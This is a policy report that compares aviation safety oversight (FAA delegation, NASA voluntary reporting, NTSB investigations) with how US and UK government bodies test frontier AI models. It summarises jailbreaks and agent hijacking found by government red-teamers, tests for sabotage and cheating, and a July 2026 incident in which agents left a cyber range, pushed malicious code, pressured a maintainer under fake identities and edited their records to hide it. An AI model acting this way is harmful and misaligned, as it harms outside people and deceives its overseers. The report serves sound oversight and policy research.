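Delegation weakened the FAA's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the plane, but none was specifically about MCAS, its automated flight-control software. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39% of respondents felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

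The representatives could also stay silent without breaking the rules. Boeing delivered most MAX planes with an inoperative alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. One representative knew and did not tell the FAA. According to a letter by DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, the FAA took no action against the unit's members because they had followed their approved process.

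But delegation did not cause every failure. Boeing's chief technical pilot sent the request about the manual straight to an FAA official, so keeping all the work inside the agency would not have prevented that mistake. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training reviewers about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted that pilot. The joint review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

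The more basic failure was that Boeing decided what deserved the FAA's attention. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the Inspector General explaining that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it. AI testing could easily fail in the same way. If minor updates get shallower tests, as the Access Levels allow, a developer that alone decides which models are minor updates also decides how closely outsiders examine them.

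The joint review is an encouraging precedent for outside evaluators. Its members met in person for a total of four weeks and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents that Boeing held. In that time they worked out how the FAA had lost track of MCAS. They knew which system to study because two crashes had already happened. But they also examined all the material on that system as a single group, which the FAA never did.

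### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Elias describes several provisions that respond directly to the MAX:

- Manufacturers of airliners must disclose safety-critical information, including how automated systems work and how they can fail, and must keep doing so as they discover more. The FAA can fine them up to $1 million per violation.
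- The FAA may not delegate a system's safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- The FAA must decide at several points during certification whether a system is new or unusual, instead of waiting for the manufacturer to call it so.
- The FAA approves or rejects each new member of a company's unit. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers may not harass members or give them other work that interferes with their duties.
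- FAA advisers work with the units at large manufacturers, and neither the company nor the FAA may stop the two groups from talking to each other.

The Act also created a temporary panel of 24 experts, which is a better model for AI than the delegation programme. They came from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and manufacturers, along with a lawyer and two independent engineers. They could visit companies in the programme, interview employees and read records, including trade secrets covered by nondisclosure agreements, if a majority of the panel thought each step necessary. The FAA had to publish the panel's report within five days of receiving it, and the manufacturers had no right to approve the text.

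The panel's February 2024 report made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agrees with all of them and promises to track each one. The FAA can also limit or end Boeing's delegated authority if Boeing does not follow through.

The evidence on the reforms overall is mixed. HSToday reports that when the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them to Boeing. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that during the recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions. The Department of Transportation OIG's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing's unit was still not independent enough. The FAA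 accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the audit's web page lists two as still open, including one to update the rule for certifying changes to older designs.

### Reports that pilots and airlines volunteer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misread the same approach six weeks earlier and barely missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

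The FAA responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes, but few trusted the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral host and founded the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what went wrong and gives a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and can call the person with questions.
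3. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name on it, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
4. The analysts remove other identifying details and add many of the reports to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will waive the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person has had no other violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and now gets around 100,000 a year.

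Airlines have their own safety programmes. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees submit safety reports to a committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance, the airline downloads data from routine flights to look for patterns such as planes landing too fast. Since 2007, much of this data has also gone into a national pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the nonprofit MITRE operates. The dozens of airlines that take part carry nearly all American airline passengers. An airline can compare its own record with the pooled average but cannot see a named competitor's data.

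Two statutes keep these submissions from the public. Section 40123 of Title 49, with the FAA's regulations in part 193, protects voluntary safety information if the FAA finds that releasing it would discourage people from submitting more. The FAA can still disclose it to correct a danger or help a criminal investigation. Section 44735 of the same title is stricter. It forbids the FAA to publicly release material from the airline programmes, or the ASIAS studies based on them, unless information that would identify the source has been removed. Since 2024 the ban has also covered other federal agencies that receive the information from the FAA.

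These laws give a company more certainty than FOIA's Exemption 4, because nobody has to argue whether the information is confidential. But the protection doesn't necessarily extend to lawsuits. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky held that the airline Comair had to give its pilots' safety reports to plaintiffs suing over a crash in Lexington.

The reports' effect on flight safety is hard to measure. In one success, the pooled data showed ground-proximity warnings clustering over hills in northern California, and the FAA adjusted routes and altitudes there. The FAA credits its wider cooperation with industry, along with new aircraft and regulations, for an 83% fall in the risk of dying on an American airline between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS existed only at the very end of that period. People also choose what to report, so the number of reports on a hazard does not show how common it is.

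The strongest evidence against relying on such systems is the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, in which an Army helicopter hit a regional jet and 67 people died. The NTSB later examined FAA data from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this data before the collision, but nobody had used it to identify the pattern and move the helicopter route.

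Secrecy can contribute to this kind of failure. The Inspector General reported in 2013 that FAA inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS, partly because airlines had shared their data on the understanding that the FAA would not use it for enforcement. Whoever sets up a similar pool for AI incidents should decide in advance who must look for dangerous patterns and who must act on them.

### Investigating a crash with the manufacturer's help

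The NTSB has only about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine and computer. It therefore invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join an investigation as "parties". The FAA is always a party. Each party supplies technical staff, who work under an NTSB investigator and help examine the wreckage, recorders and maintenance records.

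The parties may not send lawyers or insurers as representatives, and they may not release information from the investigation without the NTSB's permission. They can propose conclusions in writing, but the NTSB's staff do the analysis and its five board members decide the probable cause. The law keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for a company to be candid.

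The NTSB can enter property, inspect records and issue subpoenas, so its access does not depend on the parties' goodwill. It can also publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment. This is a sensible rule for AI because it lets the owner comment without giving them the power to block publication.

Critics object that a manufacturer facing huge lawsuits has a strong interest in the outcome. In 2000, RAND researchers hired by the NTSB to study the system warned that this conflict of interest could damage the integrity of complex investigations. They wanted the board to bring in more independent experts, but excluding the manufacturer altogether would be difficult because few other people understand its aircraft as well.

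Boeing tested the system again after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing still had not named the workers on the team that handled such panels, and Boeing then supplied the names. In June, Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation. The NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information but kept it as a party. The NTSB could do this without losing its own access to Boeing's evidence because it could still compel Boeing to provide it.

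A case closer to AI involved Tesla's Autopilot driving software. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot after the company published its own account of the crash. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigation continued without Tesla, but the NTSB can only recommend changes. The Transportation Department must answer its recommendations within 90 days, while a private company can ignore them. In 2020 the NTSB complained that Tesla had not replied to its 2017 recommendations on automated driving after 881 days, though five other carmakers had.

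### What would work without a licensing power

The three arrangements do well on different questions:

| Question | FAA certification | Voluntary reporting | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Full for the company's representatives, patchy for the FAA's own staff | Only what people choose to submit, plus routine flight data | Wreckage, recorders, factories and witnesses |
| Time | Nearly five years for the MAX | Continuous | Usually one to two years |
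| Information | Poor if the company does not point out what is new | Candid, but hard to follow up once NASA has removed the name | Strong, with company experts to explain it |
| Freedom to report | Representatives depend on their employer, while the FAA controls its own decisions | Good for anonymised findings | Good, since no party can block the report |
| Effect | The FAA can refuse to certify or ground the fleet | Weak unless someone has a duty to act | Recommendations only, and after the harm |

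Delegated certification depends most on a regulator's power to license. A representative's signature is valuable because the FAA could otherwise withhold approval, and the company takes some care in running its unit of representatives because the FAA could abolish it. Without a regulator that has such power, an AI developer's "authorised representatives" would just be its safety team. An evaluator's contract with the developer could still include aviation's rule on direct communication. The developer would name employees who may answer the evaluator's questions without first clearing their answers with management, and would promise not to punish them for doing so.

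Investigators need the power to compel evidence, but they don't need licensing power, which the NTSB lacks. METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI for each set of data on the Hugging Face attack, and subpoena power would have put them in a much stronger position. Congress could give an AI investigation board that power without creating an approval system for models.

Voluntary reporting depends only partly on licensing. Even if no one licenses AI models, Congress could protect submissions from FOIA requests and a neutral host could remove the names. But pilots report to NASA partly to protect their licences, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so a reporting system would have to protect them from that instead.

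### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA can delegate routine checks because it has detailed standards to check against, built up over decades in response to crashes. Even so, the joint review warned that as aircraft systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not guarantee safety. AI developers have far fewer agreed standards, so a delegate would often have to devise the tests as well as judge the results.

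Airlines also lose little by sharing information about hazards. A warning about a confusing runway doesn't help anyone attack them, but a report on how someone got past an AI model's safeguards could help the next attacker. Competitors might also learn something about an unreleased model from it. An AI reporting system would therefore need to limit who sees the details, even after removing the names, and would lose some of the benefit of NASA's public database.

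An airliner crash is obvious, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders that investigators can recover. But an AI model can do harm that nobody notices, and the best record is usually in the developer's logs, which the developer may have deleted by the time anyone asks for them. An AI investigation board would need a rule that makes developers keep those logs for a fixed period, in a form they cannot secretly edit.

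## Testing agreements with the US government

No American agency can block an AI model by refusing it a license, so federal evaluators test models by agreement with their developers. These agreements are mainly with CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

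Since June 2026 the White House has also been developing its own framework for reviewing models before release. Both arrangements are officially voluntary, and the government has published little about their terms.

### From the 2024 memoranda to the 2026 agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the MOUs set out how the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart.

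An MOU is usually a statement of intentions. Unless these two contain binding clauses, either company could probably have withheld a model without breaking any legal promise.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain what had changed, but it did give some details of how the testing works:

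- CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.
- Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards.
- The agreements allow for testing in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. They give regular feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes.

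Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a model with its safeguards removed. Classified testing gives CAISI an advantage that no private evaluator has, because government weapons experts can compare the model's answers with classified information without having to tell the developer which answers were right.

NIST's figure of 40 includes tests of released models as well as tests before release, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model while the developer could still easily change it. NIST also did not say how long the tests took.

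Its announcements leave out most of the terms that determine whether access is meaningful:

- which version of a model CAISI receives, and how long before launch;
- whether CAISI can fine-tune the model or look inside it;
- which of the developer's own test results it sees;
- whose computers run the tests;
- whether the developer can redact or block a report;
- whether the developer has to respond to what CAISI finds.

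Keeping the terms of these agreements secret is harder to justify than keeping details of a model secret. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a statement that CAISI gets three weeks with a helpful-only version, but readers would need that information to judge CAISI's results.

### What the consortium's CRADA restricts

NIST has disclosed more about a different contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for its AI Consortium. Companies, universities and other organisations join the consortium to work on measurement methods and draft standards. Members can contribute models, but NIST does not use the consortium to evaluate commercial products. The contract's terms therefore show how NIST handles outside partners, but they are not evidence of what OpenAI or Google agreed to.

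NIST founded the consortium in 2023 and gave it a new name and broader goals in May 2026. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July, describes an amended CRADA with strict rules on who takes part and what they can say:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| People | The CRADA must name everyone who contributes, even informally or temporarily |
| Statements about the consortium | Members may use only a short text that NIST has approved |
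| Social media | Members may share published information about the consortium's work only if NIST was the original source |
| Opinion articles | Members send the draft to NIST, whose staff review and clear it |

The first rule would suit a testing agreement because it would give the developer a complete list of the people who could see its secrets. The developer could check beforehand whether any of them had a conflict of interest and, if a secret leaked, would know who could have seen it.

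The rules on speech would suit it badly because they cover even statements that contain no secrets, such as a member's complaint that the consortium is too slow. NIST has a reasonable interest in stopping companies from advertising a government endorsement, and the approved text includes a sentence that says there is none. But a ban on misleading claims of endorsement would achieve that without requiring members to get their opinions cleared. An evaluator that also belongs to the consortium should check whether the clearance rule could apply to its own reports.

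NIST has not said whether its testing agreements with developers are CRADAs too. If they are not, the CRADA statute's protection for joint results does not apply, and a developer has to rely more on FOIA's Exemption 4.

### Fixes that followed government tests

NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. Two developers have supplied some.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws. Each looked harmless because of OpenAI's other defences, but CAISI's staff combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and got past those defences about half the time. An attacker could have used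 this method to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic published a similar account the same month, covering its work with both CAISI and UK AISI. Government testers fooled the filters on its models with a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. They also built a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and in response Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic does not separate the two institutes' contributions, so CAISI's share is uncertain.

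These are good results, and the OpenAI case is unusually clear because the flaw, the fix and the time between them are all public. But both accounts come from the developers, who chose which findings to describe. Both also concern security flaws, which a company wants to fix anyway, so they don't show what a developer would do if removing a danger CAISI found required postponing a release.

CAISI has published unflattering results itself. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart released a report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had released the model a few weeks earlier, so the public learned about the weakness too late to influence the launch.

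### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

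1. Officials develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at cyberattack and defence, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. Confidentiality, security and nondisclosure requirements apply.
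4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period in the order ends when the trusted partners get the model. The public may wait longer, although several summaries describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order sets 30 days as the maximum, and a full period would contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which about meets the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues treat as a minimum.

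The order covers a narrow set of risks, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. CAISI's agreements have no such limit, which is one reason to keep them alongside the new framework. The order does not name CAISI and gives NIST's director only a consulting role.

*New AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, points out that the confidentiality terms matter to developers because they could help keep a model's details from being released to the public on request. But the executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue the government for breaking it. The developer would need a separate written agreement with its own remedies.

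### How voluntary the review is

The order does not allow section 3 to be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for developers who decline to take part. But in a law firm analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that developers who refuse could lose government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners.

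On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau used a stronger power to send Anthropic a directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The filing states that nobody had used this power before to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of trusted partners, whom the government did not publicly name. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30.

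*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government worked with Anthropic on the security of its models before they returned to the market. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

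After June, a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing would have to consider that the government might take it off the market. The Anthropic directive is also the clearest case of the government's concerns delaying a frontier model. Its legal force came from export-control law, not from the testing agreements. There is no published standard the public can use to judge whether the suspension was justified.

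### The framework the government kept secret

An unnamed White House official told reporters on August 3 that the framework was finished. The official reportedly said it was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to discuss it. Forlini's sources called the document a draft, so it may not have been final.

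Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records under FOIA on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and that nobody should have to trust it to review models fairly in secret.

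The White House science office sent 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) published some of them, which were almost entirely blank. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused to release the key documents on October 30 despite the agreement.

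The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. There were 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; another statute; privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites for the framework's legal basis | 7 | Privileged government communications |
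| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; another statute; confidential business information |

The index describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore approving recipients by late June, more than a month before it finished the framework.

The government's reasons for secrecy vary in strength. Its claim that it can withhold the partners' names is plausible after *Argus Leader*, because it says it derived the names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

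The government's claims for withholding the framework look weaker. FOIA's national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the official had reportedly called the framework unclassified in August. The government can classify a document after someone requests it, but it must follow stricter procedures. The exemption for privileged communications covers records within or between agencies, and the government had already discussed the framework with companies. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6.

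### CAISI's independence

CAISI has also become less open. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. It still wasn't publishing in November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Its leadership has been unstable too. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running CAISI as well.

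Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, had described a more formal plan in October. Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to its science director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

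Critics told the AP that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters thought that CAISI might gain influence and money. Both could be right. If the White House decides which models go to which partners, evaluators who report to it can quickly warn the people in charge. But those people also promote the American AI industry and negotiate with its largest companies, so they may not want the warning published.

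CAISI has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few weeks of testing costs about $300,000. At that price, CAISI's entire budget would pay for about 33 tests and leave nothing for research or standards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### What should be public, and who should check it

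The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks classified. A developer that knew the questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Realistic hacking tests may also use system flaws that the government still has to repair. An attacker might learn from the names of trusted partners which hospitals or utilities have early access to the best defences, and which do not.

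The voluntary approach also has advantages. Officials could start testing without waiting for Congress, and can revise their agreements as models change. A developer that trusts the testers may show them more than a statute would require. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline testing, and the public might never find out.

None of this justifies hiding the procedure. Protect Democracy has said that it wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, and an explanation of how the government chooses partners, but not the benchmarks or the threshold. Without the selection criteria, a company left off the list cannot tell whether officials had a security concern or were favouring a competitor. Protect Democracy also points out that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour seen in the attack on Hugging Face, so they may duplicate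 the government's work or leave a gap. Smaller developers that were not invited have to guess at terms the largest developers already know.

The government could publish the rules for deciding who reviews a model, how long reviewers have, how partners qualify and how a developer can appeal. It could also report how many models it has reviewed and how often a developer made changes as a result. The test questions, the detailed scores and the names of the most sensitive partners could stay secret.

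Even if the rules were published, outsiders would have to trust that the government had followed them unless independent assessors could check. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing's certification unit is a useful precedent because it had access to trade secrets and a guarantee that its report would be published. Members of a similar panel for AI would need security clearances, and each would add some risk of a leak. Limiting the panel to five or six people who inspected a sample of completed reviews once a year would keep that risk small. They could report whether CAISI or the White House had suppressed a serious finding, which neither the developer nor the government has much incentive to reveal.

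### How the agreements do on the five questions

| Question | CAISI's agreements | The White House framework |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Good for dangerous abilities, since developers often remove safeguards; no public evidence of access to internals | Covers only models with advanced cyber abilities; the kind of access is secret |
| Time | Not public | At most 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
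| Information | CAISI can draw on classified expertise; what developers tell it is not public | Not public |
| Freedom to report | CAISI published critical results in 2024 but had stopped publishing by August 2026 | Poor, since even the rules are secret |
| Effect | Documented fixes to security flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic; CAISI cannot delay a release | Influences who gets a model early; any power to stop a release comes from other laws, such as export controls |

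## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI can test unreleased models only if developers let it. The British government founded it in November 2023 and runs it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need new legislation to get one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AISI also writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

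Developers have reasons to cooperate with UK AISI. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and has attracted skilled people although it pays less than the developers do. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. A developer that takes part can learn about flaws before attackers find them, and may hope that a voluntary system will make a compulsory one unnecessary.

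DSIT also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic, which has announced that the department chose it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. DSIT is therefore working with a company whose models it is responsible for testing, and its ministers might prefer not to hear that the company's latest model is dangerous. UK AISI has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to Anthropic.

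### What binds the staff to secrecy

The Civil Service Code forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave their jobs. The criminal law is narrower. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant can go to prison for up to two years for a damaging leak, but only in certain subject areas, such as defence, intelligence, international relations and crime. A method for getting past a model's safeguards might be covered, because the Act includes information likely to lead to an offence, but a training method probably would not be.

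Britain has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. However, under the National Security Act 2023, anyone who discloses a trade secret without authority on behalf of a foreign power, whether an official or a private evaluator, can face up to 14 years in prison. For other leaks of commercial secrets, a developer would mostly have to rely on contract and the civil law of confidence.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information from disclosure if a company supplied it in confidence and could sue over its release. This exemption may not cover UK AISI's test results, because UK AISI produces them itself. American law has the same gap. A second exemption protects commercial interests, but officials have to weigh those interests against the public interest in disclosure. A developer that wants more certainty, or an evaluator that wants a right to publish, needs a separate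 agreement.

### What the memoranda promise

The government's published memoranda with developers contain few specific promises. The most useful memorandum is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), in which Google DeepMind undertakes to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The two also plan to exchange more technical information about what models can do, including signs that AI progress is accelerating.

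The memorandum doesn't define "priority technical access". The term could mean a helpful-only version six weeks before launch, or an ordinary account with higher usage limits on launch day. The memorandum requires a separate agreement before the parties share personal data, and it doesn't commit Google to giving UK AISI any training data or internal test results. It has no clause on publication, so it neither protects UK AISI's right to report nor gives Google a veto.

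Google DeepMind and UK AISI announced a separate research memorandum on the same day. Writing for Google, Isaac and Larter (2025) say in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it covers joint reports and access to "proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's shorter announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions shared data and ideas but not models. The research topics include monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy. Joint publication suits this kind of research, but it would be a bad rule for a safety test because either party could delay the report.

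The UK government's earlier *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) promise even less.

| Developer | Access to models | Information | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2025) | No promise | Continued joint research on abilities and security risks | No clause | No fixed term |
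| OpenAI (July 2025) | No promise | "May include" a new programme for sharing technical information | No clause | No fixed term |
| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | "Priority technical access" | More exchange on abilities, economic effects and security risks | No clause | 36 months |

None of the three memoranda is legally binding, but all of them allow for separate binding agreements. Those agreements presumably contain the working terms, such as who may see what and when. The memoranda are also a poor guide to the access UK AISI gets. Anthropic made no promise about models in its memorandum, yet it has given UK AISI some of the deepest access on record.

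### The testing record

By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release, and by the end of 2025 it had assessed about 30 models. It also tests models that are already public, so it assessed fewer than that before release.

Several of its projects show how deep the access can go:

- Developers let UK AISI switch off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.
- For an investigation it published in October 2026, UK AISI read the full written reasoning of every model it analysed, including models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.
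- In 2025 it tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model might pursue goals its developer did not intend.
- By July 2026 its staff had attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, according to AISI's blog.

UK AISI also researches methods for examining a model's internals. But in their survey, Charnock and colleagues found no outside test of a closed model that included this kind of access, and UK AISI relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning in its October investigation.

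DSIT's annual report credits UK AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Developers may not have fixed all of them. The best-documented fix is still Anthropic's 2025 redesign of part of its safeguards, for which UK AISI shares credit with CAISI.

Some of UK AISI's test results have been reassuring, and others less comfortable for developers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of sabotage in tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

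### When the White House asked to go first

On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) states that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Executive Order 14409 had already invited developers to give US agencies early access, but this request also asked them to delay UK access.

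Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, which it initially offered only to certain US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. OpenAI's actions are less clear because the company declined to comment.

A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make American systems secure before the models went to partners. The argument has some force, because a model skilled at hacking might find flaws in government systems. The official also said that going first had been US policy "with every new frontier model", so it is unclear why developers needed a new request.

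On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had immediately responded. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. UK AISI probably went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, but it had received the model by October 23, when it published results for it and Opus 5.5.

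Agreements between the two governments did not prevent the dispute. In 2024 their institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. In a *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology, a later US administration and Britain promised to strengthen the partnership and exchange staff. Like the memoranda with developers, these agreements mainly stated what each side intended to do.

A binding contract with the developers might not have helped much either, because the US government could restrict a model by law, as it had shown in June with its export-control directive to Anthropic. But a contract could still require a developer to tell UK AISI when another government has asked it to wait, and guarantee UK AISI a minimum number of working days with the model before launch, counted from the day access starts.

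### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use.

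In 10 of the runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public instructions that later agents found and used. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

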